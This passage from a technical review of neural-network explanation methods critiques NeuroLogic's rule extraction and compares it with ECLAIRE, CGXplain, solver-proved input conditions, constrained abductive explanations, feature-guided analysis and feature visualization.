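- ¬(P₃ ∨ P₄ ∨ P₈ ∨ P₁₀ ∨ P₁₁) ⇒ Versicolor

Versicolor has no predicates of its own, so its rule relies on the absence of the other species' predicates. According to Geng and colleagues, these rules make the same confusions between species as the network. Their pattern counts imply two mistakes on the training flowers and one on the test flowers, all of them Versicolors that look like Virginicas. However, the merging makes the Virginica and Versicolor rules overlap. For one Virginica in the training set and two in the test set, P₅, P₆ and P₉ are true but P₈ is false. If the Setosa predicates are false for these flowers, as one would expect, they satisfy both rules, and the match with the network depends on giving the Virginica rule precedence.

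Geng and colleagues then ground the Setosa rule in a box. They give its bounds in standardised units, which measure each feature in standard deviations from its average. With the dataset's published averages, one can convert them back to centimetres:

| Measurement | Box for Setosa | Range of all 150 flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 4.3 to 7.9 | 4.3 to 7.9 |
| Sepal width | 2.0 to 4.4 | 2.0 to 4.4 |
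| Petal length | 1.0 to 2.45 | 1.0 to 6.9 |
| Petal width | 0.1 to 2.5 | 0.1 to 2.5 |

Three of the four intervals contain every flower, so Geng and colleagues drop them. The remaining rule is that a flower is a Setosa if its petals are at most 2.45 cm long. The size penalty had little visible effect here. A tight box would have ended at 5.8 cm for sepal length and 0.6 cm for petal width, the largest values of any Setosa.

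The Virginica rule requires petals up to 1.75 cm wide to be at least 4.95 cm long, and wider petals to be at least 4.75 cm long. This two-step boundary approximates a slanted one, along which the required length falls as width increases.

Geng and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.83% for the box rules and 96.67% for an ordinary decision tree. The first figure must be for the 120 training flowers, because 115 out of 120 is 95.83% and no whole number out of 30 or 150 gives the same result. If the tree's figure is also for those flowers, the tree got 116 right, one more than the box rules. Even that difference is doubtful, because the printed rules don't seem to produce the reported accuracy. If every flower outside the Setosa and Virginica rules counts as a Versicolor, the rules misclassify only four of the 150 flowers, so they can't make five mistakes on 120 of them. The reported accuracy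 must depend on some other choice, perhaps a different treatment of Versicolor.

If the reported figures are correct, the network misclassifies two training flowers and the box rules misclassify five. They therefore disagree on three to seven flowers, so the boxes' fidelity to the network is between 94.2% and 97.5%.

### The network or the flowers

A rule with high fidelity to the network may still describe the data rather than the network. The longest petal of any Setosa is 1.9 cm, and the shortest petal of any other iris in the dataset is 3.0 cm. Any threshold between these values separates Setosa perfectly from the rest, so the flowers give no evidence about where in the gap the network changes its answer. The rule's threshold, 2.45 cm, is the exact midpoint, which is where decision-tree software normally puts a split when given only the measurements and the species names.

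The other three thresholds, 1.75, 4.75 and 4.95 cm, also lie halfway between two steps of the measurements, which are recorded to 0.1 cm. If the network's weights had set the boundaries, all four would be unlikely to fall on halfway points. The positions of the thresholds seem to come from the flower measurements, and the network was at most compatible with them.

That part could still matter, because if the three Setosa predicates are true throughout the box, "petals at most 2.45 cm long" is a sufficient condition for them. That would be a surprising fact about the network, since the box includes flowers with petals 1 cm long and 2.5 cm wide, which look nothing like a Setosa. Sampling was unnecessary for a network this small, because three sums, one for each predicate at its worst corner, would show whether the predicates hold throughout the box. Even checking all 16 corners for each predicate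 would take only 48 sums.

A successful check would guarantee that the predicates hold, but not that the prediction is Setosa. The step from P₃ ∧ P₁₀ ∧ P₁₁ to Setosa comes from patterns in the training data, which include no flowers with short, very wide petals. The check also wouldn't show that the predicates become false above 2.45 cm. They could stay true up to 2.9 cm without changing the rule's accuracy on real flowers.

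None of this matters to someone who wants to identify irises, because the rule works. But it is a weak explanation of the network until someone calculates where the predicates switch. Retraining from different starting weights could move that point, while a rule that places its threshold in the middle of the gap might not change.

### Learning a condition for each predicate

The later version of NeuroLogic replaces the box program with learning from examples. Neither its main text nor its appendix includes pixel conditions.

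For each predicate, Geng and colleagues look for an expression φ that minimises

(classification error of φ) + λ × (complexity of φ),

where complexity could be the number of terms. They call this program synthesis because φ can be any expression in a small formal language. Its basic statements compare a function of the features with a threshold, and "and", "or" and "not" combine them. The function can be a single feature, a weighted sum, a polynomial or a trigonometric function.

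The choice of language is a prior. A language with weighted sums can reproduce any first-layer predicate exactly, but the result is the same inequality we wanted to explain. A language restricted to tests on single features gives decision trees. Each path through a tree bounds some of the features and so describes a box, and the whole tree describes a set of boxes. Unlike the box program, a tree learner doesn't use the weights, so it can handle predicates in any layer of the network, but it guarantees nothing about inputs between the examples.

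In the tabular experiments, Geng and colleagues do all the grounding with C5.0, a standard decision-tree learner. The results therefore don't test the richer expressions, which are the main advantage they claim over older methods. The predicates are also on the last hidden layer, so the worst-corner sum can't check the trees.

### Fitting each predicate on its own class

The procedure published by Geng and colleagues has a flaw. For a predicate belonging to class c, it takes both the inputs that make the predicate true and those that make it false from class c alone. But NeuroLogic chooses predicates that are true for most of their own class and false for most other inputs, so the better the predicate, the fewer inputs in class c make it false.

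In the toy example of left-hand strokes, 36 of the 40 strokes satisfied the predicate, and so did 6 of the other 60 images. A learner given only the 40 strokes can score 90% with the expression "always true", and a complexity penalty favors that answer. On all 100 images, "always true" matches the predicate only 42 times.

Iris is a more extreme case. P₃, P₁₀ and P₁₁ are true for all 40 Setosas in the training set, so the recipe would find no counterexamples and could learn only "always true". It could not learn the petal-length rule, because petal length distinguishes Setosa from the other species, and the learner would get no examples of those. When a class contains counterexamples, the tree learns what separates typical from untypical members, which may be unrelated to what separates the class from others.

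If the groundings came from this recipe, the rules would often accept inputs from the wrong class, which is hard to reconcile with the reported fidelity of 90% or more. Perhaps the software used inputs from every class, or the reported fidelity describes the rules before grounding. In any case, a simple remedy is to fit the condition for each hidden rule on the whole training set, as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues do in their method, ECLAIRE.

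Using the whole set can create the opposite imbalance when there are many classes. On a task whose classes were the 26 letters of the alphabet, each hidden condition was true for only a small share of the examples, and ECLAIRE's fidelity was 55.7%, compared with 60.3% for a tree trained directly on the network's answers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the lower fidelity to this imbalance, which decision trees handle badly. When they let ECLAIRE also extract rules directly from the input features, its fidelity rose to 64.7%.

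### Fidelity on the benchmarks

Geng and colleagues compare NeuroLogic with ECLAIRE and with CGXplain, the method of Hemker and colleagues, which uses linear programming instead of trees to choose a small set of rules. There are four tasks:

- XOR is artificial. Each of its 1,000 examples has ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if exactly one of the first two numbers rounds to 1. The other eight are irrelevant.
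- METABRIC-ER asks whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors, given 1,000 features for each of 1,980 patients.
- METABRIC-Hist asks which of two common types a breast tumour belongs to, given the activity of 1,004 genes in 1,694 patients.
- MAGIC asks whether a telescope recorded gamma rays or background radiation, given ten features of 19,020 events.

The average fidelity over five splits of the data was:

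| Task | ECLAIRE | CGXplain | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| METABRIC-ER | 94.7% | 94.7% | 92.7% |
| METABRIC-Hist | 89.4% | 89.1% | 92.0% |
| MAGIC | 87.4% | 91.5% | 90.8% |

NeuroLogic leads only on METABRIC-Hist, where its lead is smaller than its standard deviation across the splits, 3.5 points. The task is also a poor test because 91.3% of the tumours are of one type. Always predicting that type would be more accurate than any of the three rule sets, whose accuracies range from 88.9% to 90.7%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore prefer the area under the ROC curve, which a constant answer can't inflate, but the later NeuroLogic paper doesn't report it.

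NeuroLogic's clearest advantage is speed. On METABRIC-ER it took 6 seconds, compared with 124 for ECLAIRE and 463 for CGXplain. It was the fastest of the three on every task because it builds its rules at a single layer instead of rewriting them layer by layer.

### Rule length

Geng and colleagues also claim much shorter rules, but they compare NeuroLogic's average clause length with the total number of terms in the rule sets from CGXplain and ECLAIRE. On METABRIC-Hist, their main example, they give an average clause length of 2.7 terms for NeuroLogic and 27.8 for CGXplain. In Hemker and colleagues' results, 27.8 is the total number of terms in a rule set, which has 5.2 rules on average. On XOR, Geng and colleagues list an average clause length of 263 for ECLAIRE, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report 87 rules with an average of 3.03 terms, or about 263 terms in total.

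NeuroLogic's own figures can't be totals. On XOR it has 10.8 clauses and a stated length of 6.8, and a rule set can't have fewer terms than clauses. Geng and colleagues noticed that the two earlier papers disagreed about length, decided that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had underestimated it, and said that they would follow Hemker and colleagues. The comparison looks different when every method has the same measure. Here the first number is the average number of terms per rule, and the number in brackets is the approximate total:

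| Task | ECLAIRE | CGXplain | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 3.0 (263) | 2.9 (10) | 6.8 (73) |
| METABRIC-ER | 2.8 (138) | 3.7 (22) | 3.7 (21) |
| METABRIC-Hist | 2.5 (75) | 5.3 (28) | 2.7 (10) |
| MAGIC | 3.8 (1,513) | 1.6 (12) | 3.6 (22) |

NeuroLogic's rule sets are still far smaller than ECLAIRE's, because they contain far fewer rules. Compared with CGXplain's, they are smaller on METABRIC-Hist, about equal on METABRIC-ER, and larger on XOR and MAGIC. These totals are too low if NeuroLogic's terms are hidden predicates instead of conditions on the inputs, because each predicate then needs its own tree before anyone can apply the rule to a measurement.

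XOR is the only task with a known ideal answer, which is four rules with two terms each. CGXplain came close to those eight terms with ten, and its thresholds were nearly the ones that generated the labels. But Hemker and colleagues first fit rules to the network's outputs alone, then add rules from the hidden layers only where these improve fidelity, and on XOR the hidden layers contributed no rules. They contributed most on the credit-risk dataset, where the network performed worst.

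Trees add a further uncertainty that averaging over different data splits doesn't show. Hemker and colleagues reran the explainers on the same network and data, changing only the random seed. CGXplain returned identical rules each time, while ECLAIRE, which relies on C5.0, returned different ones. When two groundings of the same network differ, at least part of the difference comes from the explainer.

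## Input conditions that are proved instead of assumed

A condition whose thresholds come from data still must be checked against the network. Alternatively, one can use the weights to derive a condition that holds for every possible input, with no domain prior. This works for hidden units at any depth, but the conditions tend to be long or to cover very few inputs.

### On/off patterns as inequalities

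A ReLU unit is on when its activation is above zero and off when it equals zero. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, only weighted sums remain, so every unit's value is a linear formula in the inputs. Each fixed unit also adds an inequality, since its sum must be positive if it is on and zero or negative if it is off. The inputs that satisfy all these inequalities form a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, prove this for any pattern that includes, along with each unit, all the units that feed into it. The same reasoning gave the three alternatives for the toy network's deeper predicate, one for each way of having at least one lower unit on.

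Their example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers:

- a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- c = max(0, 0.5a − 0.2b) and d = max(0, 0.1b − 0.5a)

It predicts class 1 when c is larger than d. For the input (1, −1), a is 2, b is 0, c is 1 and d is 0, so the prediction is class 1. The first layer's pattern is "a on, b off", which means

x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

Under this pattern, c equals 0.5 × (x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and d is 0. Every input that satisfies the two inequalities therefore belongs to class 1. The same calculation expresses hidden predicates in the second layer in terms of the inputs. For example, within this region, c ≥ 1 is equivalent to x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2.

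The region does not contain all of class 1. The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) both switch on a and b, but (1, 0) belongs to class 1 and (4, 3) to class 2. Where both units are on, class 1 also requires 3x₁ > 7x₂. In this small network, the two regions merge into one exact condition, x₁ > x₂ and 3x₁ > 7x₂. A large network has too many patterns to list or merge.

Gopinath and colleagues therefore look for short patterns that alone guarantee the prediction. They start with the complete pattern of one input and use Reluplex, a program that proves statements about ReLU networks, to test what they can leave out. They drop whole layers, beginning with the last, until the guarantee fails. They then restore the layer whose removal broke the guarantee and try dropping its units one at a time. In the example, this reduces four units to "a on, b off".

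The method was also applied to an MNIST network with ten layers of ten units. Half of the 22 patterns listed hold for 19 or fewer of the 60,000 training images. The broadest holds for 3,904 images that the network labels 6. It fixes eleven units, so it is equivalent to eleven inequalities on the input, each with 784 weights. Patterns that fix units in a later layer and leave the earlier layers free can be shorter and broader. One with six units in the seventh layer holds for 5,333 images labelled 0. But such a pattern corresponds to a union of many convex regions, so describing it in terms of the input again requires a long list of alternatives.

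Proved conditions are easier to read when there are few inputs. ACAS Xu advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft, and the network that Gopinath and colleagues analysed receives five measurements, such as distance and speed. For one set of measurements, they proved that the distance and two angles guarantee a certain pattern in the hidden units of the second layer, whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Domain experts confirmed that this condition was valid and new to them.

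They also fitted boxes inside the convex regions with a linear program that tests each inequality only at the box's worst corner. This is an exact shortcut that the NeuroLogic box program lacks. In the two-input example, one such box has x₁ between −0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −3 and −1. The ACAS Xu boxes are readable but often thin. In 16 of the 20 listed boxes from proved patterns, the intruder's heading can take only one value.

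### Thresholds and automatic proofs in Prophecy

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that automates this work and allows thresholds other than zero, so its rules are conjunctions of upper and lower bounds on hidden activations. The tool records the activations at a chosen layer, fits a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from them, and passes the rule with the most supporting examples to the Marabou solver.

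Marabou's proof covers an input that satisfies the rule only if each pixel, and each activation in the chosen layer, stays within the range found among the rule's supporting training images. If the proof fails, Prophecy narrows the claim by fixing the activations to those of a single image, and then fixes the pixels as well. The claim is then about one image and is trivially true. A proof that succeeds at a later stage therefore establishes less.

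A rule for the digit 5 succeeded at the first stage in 15 seconds. It has twelve bounds on the ten units of the network's last layer and holds for 4,332 training images. These units are presumably the output scores for the ten digits. If so, the rule mostly restates how the network chooses its answer. Its bounds alone wouldn't guarantee a 5, because the score for 5 only has to exceed 2,202.6 while the score for 9 can be as high as 2,664, so the proof would also have to rely on the ranges taken from the images. For a rule for the digit 2 on the previous layer, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3, and the whole process took 20 minutes.

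Without a proof, such rules can fail on new inputs. Gopinath and colleagues also applied Prophecy to CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, to predict when it would label cars and trucks correctly. A rule with six conditions was right on every training image that satisfied it, but on only 67% of the new images that did.

### Reading a region off a proof

A solver's proof can supply the input condition. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, define a space explanation as any formula about the input that guarantees a given class. To find one, they give a solver four statements: a description of the network, the permitted range of each feature, the exact values of one input, and the claim that the network assigns that input to a different class. The solver proves that these statements contradict each other. A Craig interpolant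 extracted from the proof is a condition on the input that keeps only the information about it that the proof used.

Suppose that a classifier outputs "yes" when x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 and receives the input (3, 1). The input satisfies x₁ ≥ 3 and x₂ ≤ 1, which together imply x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2. This contradicts x₁ − x₂ < 1, which a "no" would require. The intermediate step, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2, is an interpolant. It holds for the input, rules out a "no", and covers infinitely many other inputs. The same proof yields a weaker interpolant, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1, which covers even more. To ground a hidden predicate in this way, one would replace "the network gives a different class" with "the unit's activation is below its threshold".

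Labbaf and colleagues tested several ways of extracting interpolants. These are the average results for one that produces fairly large regions:

| Network | Input features | Hidden units | Time per explanation | Inequalities | After full simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack risk | 13 | 50 | 0.04 s | 51.0 | 6.4, taking 8 s |
| Obesity level | 15 | 10 + 20 + 10 | 0.30 s | 46.1 | Timed out |
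| MNIST | 784 | 200 | 10.42 s | 209.0 | Timed out |

The number of inequalities is almost exactly the number of hidden units plus the number of competing classes (50 + 1, 40 + 6 and 200 + 9). This suggests that an unsimplified explanation is close to the complete on/off pattern of the hidden units for that input, plus one comparison for each competing class. If so, the difficult step is simplification, which finished within the two-hour limit only on the heart attack network.

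Labbaf and colleagues mainly compare interpolants with interval explanations, which are boxes. On the heart network, the average box had 9.3 terms and took 0.53 seconds to find, making it much shorter than an unsimplified interpolant but slower to find. Neither kind of region contained the other. Unlike boxes, interpolants can express relationships between features, such as a level of cholesterol that matters more at some ages than at others. One explanation associates high risk with greater age and lower blood pressure, which Labbaf and colleagues describe as resembling a real-world phenomenon, although doctors usually treat high blood pressure as the danger. The proof is valid either way because it concerns only what the network does.

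The interpolation method needs a single solver call per explanation, so its running time stayed fairly stable as MNIST images were enlarged from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels. VeriX makes one call per pixel, and its running time rose steeply. When layers were added to the network, the interpolation method's running time grew faster than VeriX's.

### What the complexity results rule out

Wurm's proof that checking rules is co-NP-complete starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three options each. For any list of clauses, Wurm builds a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 only when the inputs represent a satisfying assignment. The box rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" then holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the list. A fast checker for box, linear or M-of-N rules would therefore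 solve 3SAT quickly, because linear and M-of-N rules include boxes.

The result also covers monotonicity rules. One can check such a rule by giving two copies of the network different inputs and comparing their outputs. The rule then becomes a linear rule about the combined network.

A counterexample is easy to verify if it comes with its on/off pattern, because the pattern leaves only linear inequalities to solve. The difficulty comes from the number of patterns a checker may have to consider.

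Unless P = NP, no method can check every rule on every ReLU network in polynomial time, though we can infer little from this about any particular network. Narrow conditions can always be checked quickly, because a first-layer predicate takes one sum and linear programming is fast on conditions that stay within a single complete on/off pattern. Broad conditions that cross many patterns can take much longer, but the right intermediate step can help. In the 2019 ACAS Xu experiments, Gopinath and colleagues first proved that a pattern in the fifth layer implies the advice, and then that an input region implies the pattern. This reduced one proof from 31 minutes to 7. For another property, where a direct attempt had not finished after 12 hours, they split the work into parallel jobs, the longest of which took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

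Wurm also proves that a finite list of box, linear and M-of-N rules can never fully determine a ReLU network unless its output is constant. Any network with non-constant output has a small region where the output varies but each rule's condition is either always true or always false. Rearranging the outputs within that region gives a different network that obeys the same rules. The theorem concerns numerical outputs. It doesn't apply to a hidden predicate, which is only true or false and which finitely many linear regions can describe exactly.

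### Declaring which inputs are possible

Proved explanations are long partly because a guarantee for every possible input has to cover many inputs that nobody will ever see. If the explainer states a prior as a constraint on which inputs are possible, the prior can shorten the explanation without being hidden in the method.

*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) uses a classifier that outputs yes when two binary features, x₁ and x₂, are equal. The constraint is that x₂ must be 1 whenever x₁ is 1.

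| x₁ | x₂ | Answer | Allowed by the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | No | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Without the constraint, both values are needed to guarantee the answer for (1, 1), since changing either one changes the answer. With the constraint, "x₁ is 1" is sufficient, because the only counterexample is (1, 0), which the constraint excludes. But the classifier still outputs "no" on (1, 0). Suppose x₁ records whether the patient is pregnant and x₂ whether the patient is a woman. A single data-entry error could then produce (1, 0), and the answer guaranteed by the short explanation would be wrong.

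One computes such explanations by treating the classifier's output as yes on every impossible input. Gorji and Rubin prove that each unconstrained explanation then contains a constrained one that is at least as short. Treating the output as no on impossible inputs produces the longest explanations, though it may seem more natural.

A shorter explanation can cover fewer cases. In data on patients with head injuries, each patient belongs to exactly one of seven age bands. One explanation found without this constraint listed two clinical findings and the absence of age bands 6 and 7. With the constraint, the two findings and age band 1 were also enough. This second explanation is shorter but covers only one age band instead of five.

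An explanation can also depend mostly on the constraint. For a classifier that predicts whether X has won a finished game of noughts and crosses, Gorji and Rubin added the constraint that X moves first and the players alternate. One resulting explanation for a win is that the centre, middle right and bottom middle squares are blank and the bottom right has an O. This is correct because that O cannot be part of a line, alternating turns leave O too few other marks to win, and the blank squares rule out a draw. But the explanation doesn't include any Xs, so it doesn't show where X has three in a row.

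### Constraints learned from data

*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) extracts constraints automatically by searching the training data for if-then rules without exceptions, such as "if someone is a husband, he is married". The classifiers it explains include binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. Using these rules reduced the average size of the smallest explanation from 7.51 features to 3.00 on census data used to predict income, and from 7.01 to 4.01 on a recidivism dataset.

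The rules had an average accuracy of about 99% on new data, but an if-then rule counts as satisfied whenever its "if" part is false. For example, if a rule applies to 2% of people and 1% of all people violate it, its accuracy is 99% even though it is wrong for half of the people it applies to.

Yu and colleagues therefore report which constraints each explanation needs. Their algorithm tries removing each constraint in turn and keeps it only if the guarantee fails without it. In one small example, a classifier predicts a high income for anyone who is married, and otherwise a low income for men who are not husbands. For a separated man recorded as "not in family", a full explanation needs his marital status, relationship and sex. Marital status can be dropped if every man "not in family" is separated. This constraint holds in their six-row table, but a married man who lives apart from his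 family would violate it, and the guarantee would fail. Readers can notice this problem when the constraint is shown with the explanation.

Heuristic explainers such as Anchor often give explanations that fail on some inputs, but fewer count as failures once constraints are applied. For the binarised networks, only 6.57% of Anchor's explanations held for all combinations of feature values. When Yu and colleagues excluded combinations that violate the extracted rules, the share rose to 70.1%. Most of the failures therefore depended on inputs that appear impossible from the data.

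### Explanations that name an unused feature

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that a declared constraint can produce an explanation about the wrong feature. Their classifier answers yes exactly when x₁ is 0, and the constraint again excludes (1, 0). For the input (0, 0), "x₁ is 0" guarantees a yes, but so does "x₂ is 0", because the constraint then forces x₁ to be 0. Both explanations are minimal and logically correct, although the classifier never uses x₂.

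The number of such explanations can grow exponentially. Suppose a classifier uses only the last of 21 binary features, and this feature is 1 exactly when at least ten of the other twenty are 1. If every feature is 1, there is one explanation in terms of the feature the classifier uses and 184,756 in terms of features it ignores.

Cooper and Amgoud address this by discarding an explanation if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. In the two-feature case, "x₁ is 0" covers (0, 0) and (0, 1), while "x₂ is 0" covers only (0, 0), so only the first remains. Constraints make explanations much harder to compute. Checking only a sample of the possible inputs takes far less computation, but the explanations for different inputs may be incoherent as a set.

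The remedy also does not help when two image pixels always have the same value, because the same condition on either pixel then covers the same possible inputs. Neither explanation covers more than the other, so Cooper and Amgoud's criterion keeps both, even if the network ignores one of the pixels.

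## The argument that grounding describes the explainer's assumptions

When two pixels always have the same value, an explanation can guarantee the right answer while naming the pixel that the network ignores. This is one case of a general objection to grounding, which is that a readable condition may describe what the explainer assumed and not what the network computes. The objection has four premises:

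1. A grounding can express only what its language allows.
2. People choose that language because they find it readable.
3. Networks use patterns that people do not find readable.
4. The finished explanation does not show which part of it came from a prior.

It follows that a readable grounding may misdescribe the network without any sign of it. A "language" here is the set of conditions an explainer will consider, such as boxes, counts of matching pixels or names of body parts. The argument needs all four premises. If networks used only readable patterns, a readable language could express everything they do, and if explanations showed what came from a prior, readers could allow for it.

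### Rules made of named parts

For digits and irises, the language consists of conditions on pixels or centimetres, which a computer can test. For ResNet50, the photograph classifier, Geng and colleagues used words. They masked regions of an image to find out which ones a hidden predicate depended on, then looked at those regions and named them. Two of the resulting rules are:

- nose ∧ ears ∧ legs ⇒ English Springer (a breed of spaniel)
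- tyres ∧ truck body ∧ truck head ⇒ garbage truck

The first rule covers all 892 images of English Springers, and the second covers 779 of 904 garbage trucks, or 86%. These counts presumably come from the hidden predicates, since the procedure has no automatic test for a nose.

Read literally, the first rule is false, because almost every dog has a nose, ears and legs, and ImageNet, the photo collection used to train this network, contains more than a hundred other breeds. Either the predicates respond to something narrower than the words express, such as the colouring of a springer's ears, or the rule also accepts beagles and poodles. We can't tell which from the counts, because they cover only images of springers.

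Masking shows where the evidence for a predicate is in an image, but not what that evidence is. A region with a nose in it also contains a colour, a texture and a pattern of shading. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023) makes the same distinction between "where" and "what" for all methods that score the importance of pixels. In NeuroLogic, people supply the "what". One predicate depends on the area around the nostrils and another on the area between the nostrils and the eyes. Geng and colleagues call both "nose" because it is hard to say where a nose ends.

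A third predicate, P₁₁₉₆, is described in one passage as the surroundings of a church or truck, such as sky, trees or road, and in another as the body of a garbage truck. One of these descriptions may be a misprint, but they are nearly opposite, and the rule would cover the same number of images with either one.

### Rules made of keywords

For DistilBERT, the tweet classifier, Geng and colleagues chose a language of keywords with positions, such as "lost" after the subject. They list the top 15 pairs for the class Sadness in each layer. In the first layer, 14 of the 15 use common words such as "the", "of" and "when". In the last layer, all 15 use one of seven gloomy words, including "sad", "lost" and "nightmare". They conclude that early layers deal with sentence structure and later ones with emotional content.

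Part of this result comes from the explanation language. Every entry has to be a word with a position, so the method could not find a layer that responds to "not happy", to sarcasm or to a combination of words. The first layer's predicates also have an average purity of only about 1.1, which leaves very little for any word to explain. Masking one word at a time can also miss causes. In a tweet that contains both "sad" and "nightmare", each word may be enough to keep a clause true, so masking either one has no effect and neither is identified as a cause.

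Before grounding, the rules were as accurate as the network. The keywords had an F1 score of 0.499 for Sadness (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), while EmoLex, an existing dictionary of emotion words, scored 0.297. The network's keywords are therefore better than generic ones, but they seem to lose much of what the hidden rules capture, unless the network is far worse at Sadness than at the other emotions.

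### Features that people list in advance

In feature-guided analysis, people explicitly choose the language used to explain hidden units. They list features and mark which ones each image has. The method then fits a decision tree that predicts a feature from hidden activations, and turns a branch of the tree into a rule such as "if unit 15 is at most 0.68 and unit 9 is at most 0.34, the feature is present".

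In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, the features listed for MNIST include "line", for the digits 1, 4 and 7, and "circle", for 0, 6, 8 and 9. These features come from the digit labels rather than the images, so a 2 with a loop at its foot does not count as having a circle.

To find out how much the list matters, the researchers also ran the method on all 375 possible groups of two, three or four digits. Some of the results on test images were:

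| Group | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 99.11% | 96.07% |
| 1 and 2 | 99.56% | 94.98% |
| 0, 2 and 6 | 99.29% | 95.58% |
| "Line": 1, 4 and 7 | 99.69% | 92.81% |
| "Circle": 0, 6, 8 and 9 | 99.06% | 70.73% |

A single branch has to cover more digits when the group is larger, which may explain the low recall for "circle". But 0, 2 and 6 have no obvious shape in common, and that group has higher recall than "line", which also has three digits. A network that separates the ten digits well will give a precise rule for almost any group of them, so a precision of 99% for "circle" is not evidence that the network detects circles.

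Precision was much lower when people had marked the features in the images. In the method's original tests, these features included shadows on a runway and moving pedestrians, and precision averaged 76.65% on the runway images and 74.25% on the street scenes. Those datasets had only 450 and 4,000 images, so their size may explain part of the gap.

*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) raises recall by joining several branches of a tree with "or". In its example, one rule holds for 2,900 of the 4,000 images with a feature and for 31 images without it. Another holds for the remaining 1,100 and for 221 without it. An image can follow only one branch of a tree, so the two recalls, 72.5% and 27.5%, add up to 100%. The combined rule's precision is 4,000 out of 4,252, or 94.1%. On MNIST, combining the ten best rules raised test recall by 25.76 percentage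 points and lowered precision by 0.89. Combining rules makes them more useful for finding images with a given feature, but gives no further support to the names, because a tree with enough branches can cover any group of digits.

A defender of grounding can correctly reply that every explanation needs some language. Even the exact inequality for a first-layer predicate uses the language of weighted sums. So a limited language is not a fault in itself, but it is harmful to report the best available expression without reporting how well it fits. Feature-guided analysis at least gives precision and recall for each feature. For the named parts of dogs and trucks, nobody measured whether a predicate is true when its part is visible and false when it is not.

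### How readability shapes the picture of a unit

The clearest record of people choosing a language for its readability is in feature visualization. This method starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises a unit's activation. Without further constraints, the result is an image full of fine, meaningless-looking patterns to which the unit responds strongly. According to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, anyone who wants useful images has to "impose a more natural structure". The general name for such constraints is regularisation, and they range from none at all to a choice among real photographs:

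| Constraint | Effect on the search | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | Allows any image | People can't read the result |
| Frequency penalty | Discourages differences between neighbouring pixels | Also discourages real edges |
| Robustness to transformation | Requires high activation after small shifts and rotations | Can hide a dependence on exact position |
| Learned prior | Allows only images that a second, generative network can produce | Details may come from the second network |
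| Real examples | Picks photographs with high activation | Mixes causes with things that merely accompany them |

Methods lower in this table produce images that look more natural and depend more on something other than the unit.

A single image can mislead even with mild constraints. One unit's image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When Olah and colleagues searched for several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mainly to the texture of fur. Among real photographs, it also responded to a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The grounding "there is a dog's head" would therefore have been readable but wrong. However, searching for varied images can also introduce unrelated details, and Olah and colleagues give eyes as an example.

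Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, an essay on this research, points out that researchers adjust the procedure as well as the image, keeping changes that make the images more intelligible and dropping the rest. Because the research selects for readable images, they can't serve as evidence that the units themselves are readable. The essay compares this to exploratory data analysis, which is a good source of hypotheses but can't test them because the analyst didn't fix the procedure in advance. The same caution applies to NeuroLogic's digit templates. Geng and colleagues show selected templates, such as a left-leaning and a right-leaning 1 and the upper and lower halves of a 5, but they don't count how many of the others look like parts of digits.

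Fel and colleagues measured how much activation is lost when images are made more readable. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, some coarse and some fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which sets its strength, and a phase, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes at their average over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases. The full method raised the units of one large classifier to an average activation of 5.12. When Fel and colleagues removed three steps that make the images cleaner, the activation more than doubled to 11.7, but the images' distance from real photographs of the class grew from 572 to 707 on their scale.

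The MACO paper also tested whether the images help people. Participants saw images for a unit, followed by two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and had to say which copy would activate the unit more. Among 174 participants, those with MACO images did significantly better than those with images from the 2017 method. The latter group did not differ significantly from people with no images. This counts against the objection, since images that depend heavily on a prior gave people information about a network. But the units were all output units, one for each class. Someone who recognised a shark in the image could choose the copy with the shark visible, and the word "shark" might have helped just as much.

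Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, go further and replace maximising the unit's activation with matching the activations of real reference images. They record how these activations are distributed in several layers of the network, then adjust a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class. The basic version doesn't use the weights of the class's output unit, so changing them would not change the image. The image shows how the network represents typical members of a class, which may differ from what makes the network choose that class.

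For a unit inside the network, VITAL uses the image patches that activate the unit most as references and weights each feature by its estimated relevance to the unit. For a unit that responds to ears, this weighting removes background features that are active in the same photographs. The resulting image then depends on the unit as well as on the references.

### Patterns that people cannot see

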